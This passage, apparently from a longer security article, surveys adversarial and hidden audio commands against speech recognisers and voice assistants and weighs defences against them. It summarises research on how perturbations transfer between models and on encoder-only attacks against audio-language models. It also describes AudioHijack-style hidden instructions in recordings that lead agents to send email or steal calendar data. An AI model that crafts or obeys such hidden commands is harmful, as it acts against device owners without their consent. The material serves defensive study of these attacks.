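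A masked perturbation usually depends on the parameters of one network, and companies such as Apple and Amazon do not publish their assistants' parameters. The attacker can try to refine a perturbation by querying the assistant repeatedly, but *SoK*, a 2020 overview of attacks, estimates that this takes hundreds of thousands of queries for each recording, and many services charge for every query. The attacker can instead design the perturbation on another recogniser and hope that it also works on the assistant.

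*SoK* trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings and tested whether adversarial examples transferred between them. It used 17,243 examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method and 239,968 made with another method, with target texts such as "open the door". None produced its target text on another copy, even when the two copies started training from the same random numbers, because graphics processors introduce small unpredictable differences into the calculations.

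In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues later investigated why an adversarial example made for one speech recogniser often fails on another. Nothing they changed in DeepSpeech raised its transfer rate above 0%, so they built a much simpler recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies and tested how often an example made for one copy worked on the others, then changed one part of the design at a time.

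| Design of the simple recogniser | Examples that transferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Original design | 42 |
| Learned features instead of fixed speech features | 60 |
| No recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next | 88 |
| One label for the whole recording instead of one per frame | 99 |
| Larger vocabulary | 19 |
| Longer sequences of words | 4 |

Everyday recognisers need a large vocabulary and have to handle whole sentences, and both made it harder for an attack built on one recogniser to work on another. But many newer recognisers have no recurrent network, so the results for DeepSpeech may not apply to them.

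Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested newer designs in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They altered 85 recordings to fool two openly available recognisers, then ran the files through 12 others. The added sound had about a thousandth of the power of the speech. The attack's success depended mainly on self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from speech without transcripts.

| Self-supervised pretraining of the attacked recogniser | Recognisers tested | Transfer score (%) |
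|---|---|---|
| On audiobook data like that used for the two original recognisers | 6 | 50 to 81 |
| On different or more varied data | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| None | 4 | 6 to 8 |

The score is 100% minus the word error rate for the target text, so a four-word command with one wrong word scores 75% even though it has failed. A score of 81% therefore does not mean that 81% of commands would work, but it is still far from the complete failure in the DeepSpeech tests. Some of the recognisers without self-supervised pretraining were also of the newer, non-recurrent kind, so the change in design alone cannot explain the difference. Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads separate networks to learn overlapping features.

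Recent evidence on Whisper is mixed. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four attacks designed without access to the parameters of Whisper-small, and none raised its word error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this to Whisper's ability to use the clean speech before and after the three-second stretch under attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports transfer in the other direction, with adversarial recordings made on Whisper-small also working on smaller and larger Whisper models and on recognisers from the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT families. That attack changed the features of the speech and rebuilt the sound from them, so the method may matter as much as the direction of transfer.

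### Shared components

Transfer is much less of an obstacle when the attacker can download part of the target. Many audio-language models combine a published audio encoder, the component that first processes the sound, with a language model that the developer keeps private. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs only the encoder.

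Researchers attacked Qwen2-Audio, a model whose encoder comes from Whisper. They recorded the encoder's output for a spoken command, then searched for a single perturbation that would bring the encoder's output for any other recording close to it. They did not use the language model in the search. On 1,000 recordings from each of three collections, the model transcribed the altered speech as exactly the chosen text, such as "Unlock the door", in 72.8 to 92.6% of cases on average, depending on the text.

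The test covered only one model and measured transcription rather than whether an assistant would carry out the command. The attacker also had the encoder that the model used. A company that trains a published encoder further might make the attack harder, but *SoK* suggested in 2020 that adversarial examples may still transfer between a public model and a version adapted from it. The only earlier perturbation attack known to have transferred worked on a commercial Chinese recogniser, probably because the company had adapted its recogniser from the same public model used to build the attack.

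An attack built for one audio encoder usually fails on models that use a different one. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked the audio encoder of VideoLLaMA2, a model that processes video, sound and text, and found that the perturbations had little success on models with other encoders. The perturbations changed those encoders' output, but less than they changed VideoLLaMA2's.

Knowing which published components a product contains is more important to an attacker than knowing how the whole product works. AudioHijack worked against a commercial agent that shared only its audio encoder with the model used to design the attack, though less often than against agents that also shared the language model.

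### Being accepted as authorised

Voice assistants can obey strangers even when the command is plainly audible. In 2017, a Burger King television commercial asked "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading an encyclopedia entry aloud. Google blocked the question within hours.

Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of an advert's sound, to keep its own commercials from waking Echo speakers. When a device detects its wake word, it compares the sound with these fingerprints and ignores a match. Amazon has said that its servers also look for the same audio arriving from many homes at once, which can catch broadcasts it did not know about in advance. Neither method checks whether any other voice belongs to someone with permission, so a command played in a single home would pass.

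*The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (2017) describes how a stranger speaking aloud to Alexa could open a compatible smart lock or order an $899.99 laptop on the owner's account. The laptop would go to the owner's address, but couriers usually left such orders at the front door, where a thief could pick them up.

The wake word does little to stop hidden commands. It signals that someone may be addressing the device, but everyone knows the word. Changing it stops an attack recorded with the default word, though an Echo offers only a short list of alternatives. The button that turns off the microphone is more effective, but 89% of the owners Esposito and colleagues surveyed rarely or never used it.

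A phone lock is stronger evidence because it requires a code, a fingerprint or a face. It shows that an authorised person unlocked the phone, but not that they gave the next spoken request. It offers no protection while the owner is using the phone, and little if the assistant accepts requests from the lock screen. Smart speakers usually have no lock.

### Recognising the speaker

Speaker verification compares a voice with one that the owner has recorded. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and software measures how similar the two lists, *u* and *v*, are:

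$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

If *u* is (3, 4) and *v* is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the voice, but one with a threshold of 0.98 would reject it. A high threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, perhaps because of a cold or a noisy kitchen. If the system rejects 5% of genuine requests, someone who makes 20 a day will have to repeat about one of them.

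A voice match shows that a sound resembles the owner's voice, but not that the owner is present or wants the action. An attacker may have a recording of the owner or a synthetic copy, and ultrasound can carry either. Abdullah and colleagues' garbled recordings sounded like noise but still matched the original speakers. According to Esposito and colleagues, Alexa could learn its users' voices in 2022, but Amazon did not use this to restrict actions because there were known ways to deceive such systems.

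Liveness detection defends against recordings by checking whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. Some methods detect the puffs of air that speech produces close to a microphone, and others detect low frequencies typical of loudspeakers. *SoK* reports that one method works only up to 6 cm and another needs an extra sensor. It describes a third, which works at up to 5 m, as effective even against attackers who know about it. Patrick Traynor co-wrote both *SoK* and the paper on that third method, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

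A distance of 5 m spans the length of an average American bedroom, which *SoK* gives as 11 by 16 feet (3.4 by 4.9 m), but not its diagonal. More importantly, a live voice can belong to a visitor or a child. Establishing that the owner is speaking requires both liveness detection and speaker verification, and the combined system rejects the owner whenever either check does so by mistake. Neither check helps when the owner asks an assistant to summarise a podcast file that contains a hidden instruction, because the owner's request is genuine.

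### From an accepted command to damage

According to Zhang and colleagues' *DolphinAttack* paper, an attacker could use an accepted command to open a malicious website, start a call to listen to the room, send false messages or cut off the phone's wireless connections.

Esposito and colleagues tested some of these actions with audible commands on their own devices. They turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a calendar in 8 of 9, called a chosen number in 11 of 15 and bought something in all 5, although the Echo misrecognized one order and bought a different product. The tests exploited a fault that kept the device playing at full volume after it detected the wake word. Amazon rated the reported flaws medium severity.

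Protection matters most for actions that the owner cannot undo. Amazon emails customers about a purchase, and they can cancel it. But an owner cannot take back a conversation that a stranger has overheard, and relocking a door does not help once a burglar is inside.

A device can guard against hidden commands by asking for confirmation, but Alexa accepted the answer through the same microphone, so Esposito and colleagues added a spoken "yes" about six seconds after the command. A spoken PIN is better, but someone nearby can overhear it, and the program that impersonated Alexa could have asked the owner for it.

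Requiring confirmation outside the audio channel, such as a tap on the owner's phone, prevents an attacker from using sound to approve a hidden command. The software around the assistant has to enforce this step, because a model under attack may skip it. In the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral Mini often requested confirmation before sending an email, but nothing required it to, and it didn't always do so. The confirmation message also has to name the action, as in "Send your calendar to this address?", and the software should take the details from the pending action rather than from the model's description. Someone who has to approve dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

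### Permissions and untrusted audio

Limiting an assistant's permissions reduces the damage a hidden command can do, even if the command goes undetected. An assistant that summarises recordings does not need to send email, so its developer can withhold that tool or provide it only when the user asks. This would have prevented the theft of calendar entries in the AudioHijack tests even if the model had followed every hidden instruction.

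Separating instructions from data gives stronger protection. One model can process the untrusted recording without access to any tools and return only a summary. Another part of the system has the tools, but it takes instructions only from the user and treats the summary as material to display. A hidden instruction can still make the summary false, but it cannot directly cause a payment.

The separation has to be enforced outside the model, since a written warning barely reduced most of AudioHijack's effects. The separation also rules out some useful requests, such as "do what Anna asks in this voice message", where the recording is supposed to contain instructions. When someone speaks to an assistant in a room, the request and any hidden command reach the same microphone, so software would first have to determine which voice to obey.

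These protections burden some users more than others. *SoK* notes that voice control makes devices much easier to use for older people and people with impaired vision. A mandatory tap on a phone is a small nuisance for someone on a sofa, but it can deny access to drivers, who should not be looking at a screen, and to people who cannot use their hands and may have chosen voice control for that reason.

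Developers can make confirmation less of a burden by requiring it only before actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, and by accepting other ways to confirm, such as a large physical switch, eye tracking or a trusted helper's device. A short delay with a clear notice gives the owner time to cancel, but only if the owner can perceive the notice, which rules out a flashing light for a blind person or a spoken warning for a deaf person. Restricting permissions is easier on users, since removing an unused tool adds no extra steps.

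### Attacks outside research

The commercials caused real incidents, but their commands were audible. The hidden commands described in earlier sections came from researchers' tests on their own equipment, on commercial services or with volunteers, not from confirmed criminal attacks.

The National Vulnerability Database lists a hidden-command weakness, *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), in second- and third-generation Echo Dots running one version of the Alexa software. Signals between 16 and 22 kHz could deliver security-relevant commands to these devices. According to the entry, "a substantial fraction of the commands are successful", but it gives no exact rate. It also notes that authorised people essentially never speak at these frequencies, so a device could in principle reject such commands without knowing who sent them.

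The vulnerability database GCVE (2023) has a fuller copy of the record, which includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA rated the weakness 7.6 out of 10 ("high") and noted that an attack requires some action by the user. In January 2025 it listed exploitation as "none" and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

The "none" is weaker evidence than it appears. In CISA's scheme, it means there is no evidence of active attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. But the same record links to published code and to Xia and colleagues' paper on near-ultrasonic attacks, both labeled as exploits, so the assessment seems incomplete on at least one of these points.

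GCVE also shows an automated forecast from May 2026 of a 0.66% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Such forecasts rely heavily on attacks that network sensors detect, and these sensors would not pick up a sound played in a kitchen.

A successful attack might also go unreported. The assistant's history would show a request in plain text, which the owner could easily attribute to a misheard conversation or someone else in the household. The lack of a confirmed case in these records is evidence against frequent, damaging attacks, but it doesn't rule out rare ones.

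### A remote threat, or a growing one

Soon after *DolphinAttack* appeared, Tripwire's *How hackers could send secret commands to speech recognition systems with ultrasound* said the threat was probably not worth worrying about, because the attacker had to be close and owners could restrict what a locked phone would do. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) described ultrasound as a less common threat than remote attacks because of its short range. Later researchers extended that range, but most attacks through the air still need suitable equipment, a vulnerable device and a clear path. Stealing a password this way takes more effort than sending thousands of fraudulent emails.

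Early assistants also offered attackers little beyond minor disruption. Someone who got close enough to turn off a stranger's lights gained almost nothing by it, and a victim could usually correct a false calendar entry in a minute.

Assistants that read messages, search private files and use other services give an attacker much more to gain. The attacker also doesn't need to be nearby, because the user or the assistant fetches the recording. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people download an altered podcast and 1% give it to an assistant. If 5% of those assistants use a vulnerable model and have access to email, and the attack works on half of them, one recording produces 25 victims. Attacking the same 25 people with ultrasound might take 25 visits, because the attacker would have to be near each device.

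Wide distribution also makes an attack easier to stop. Researchers can examine a public recording, and a company that identifies it can block it for all its users, as Google did with the burger commercial. An attacker who sends a different voice message to each victim avoids such a block but has to do more work per victim.
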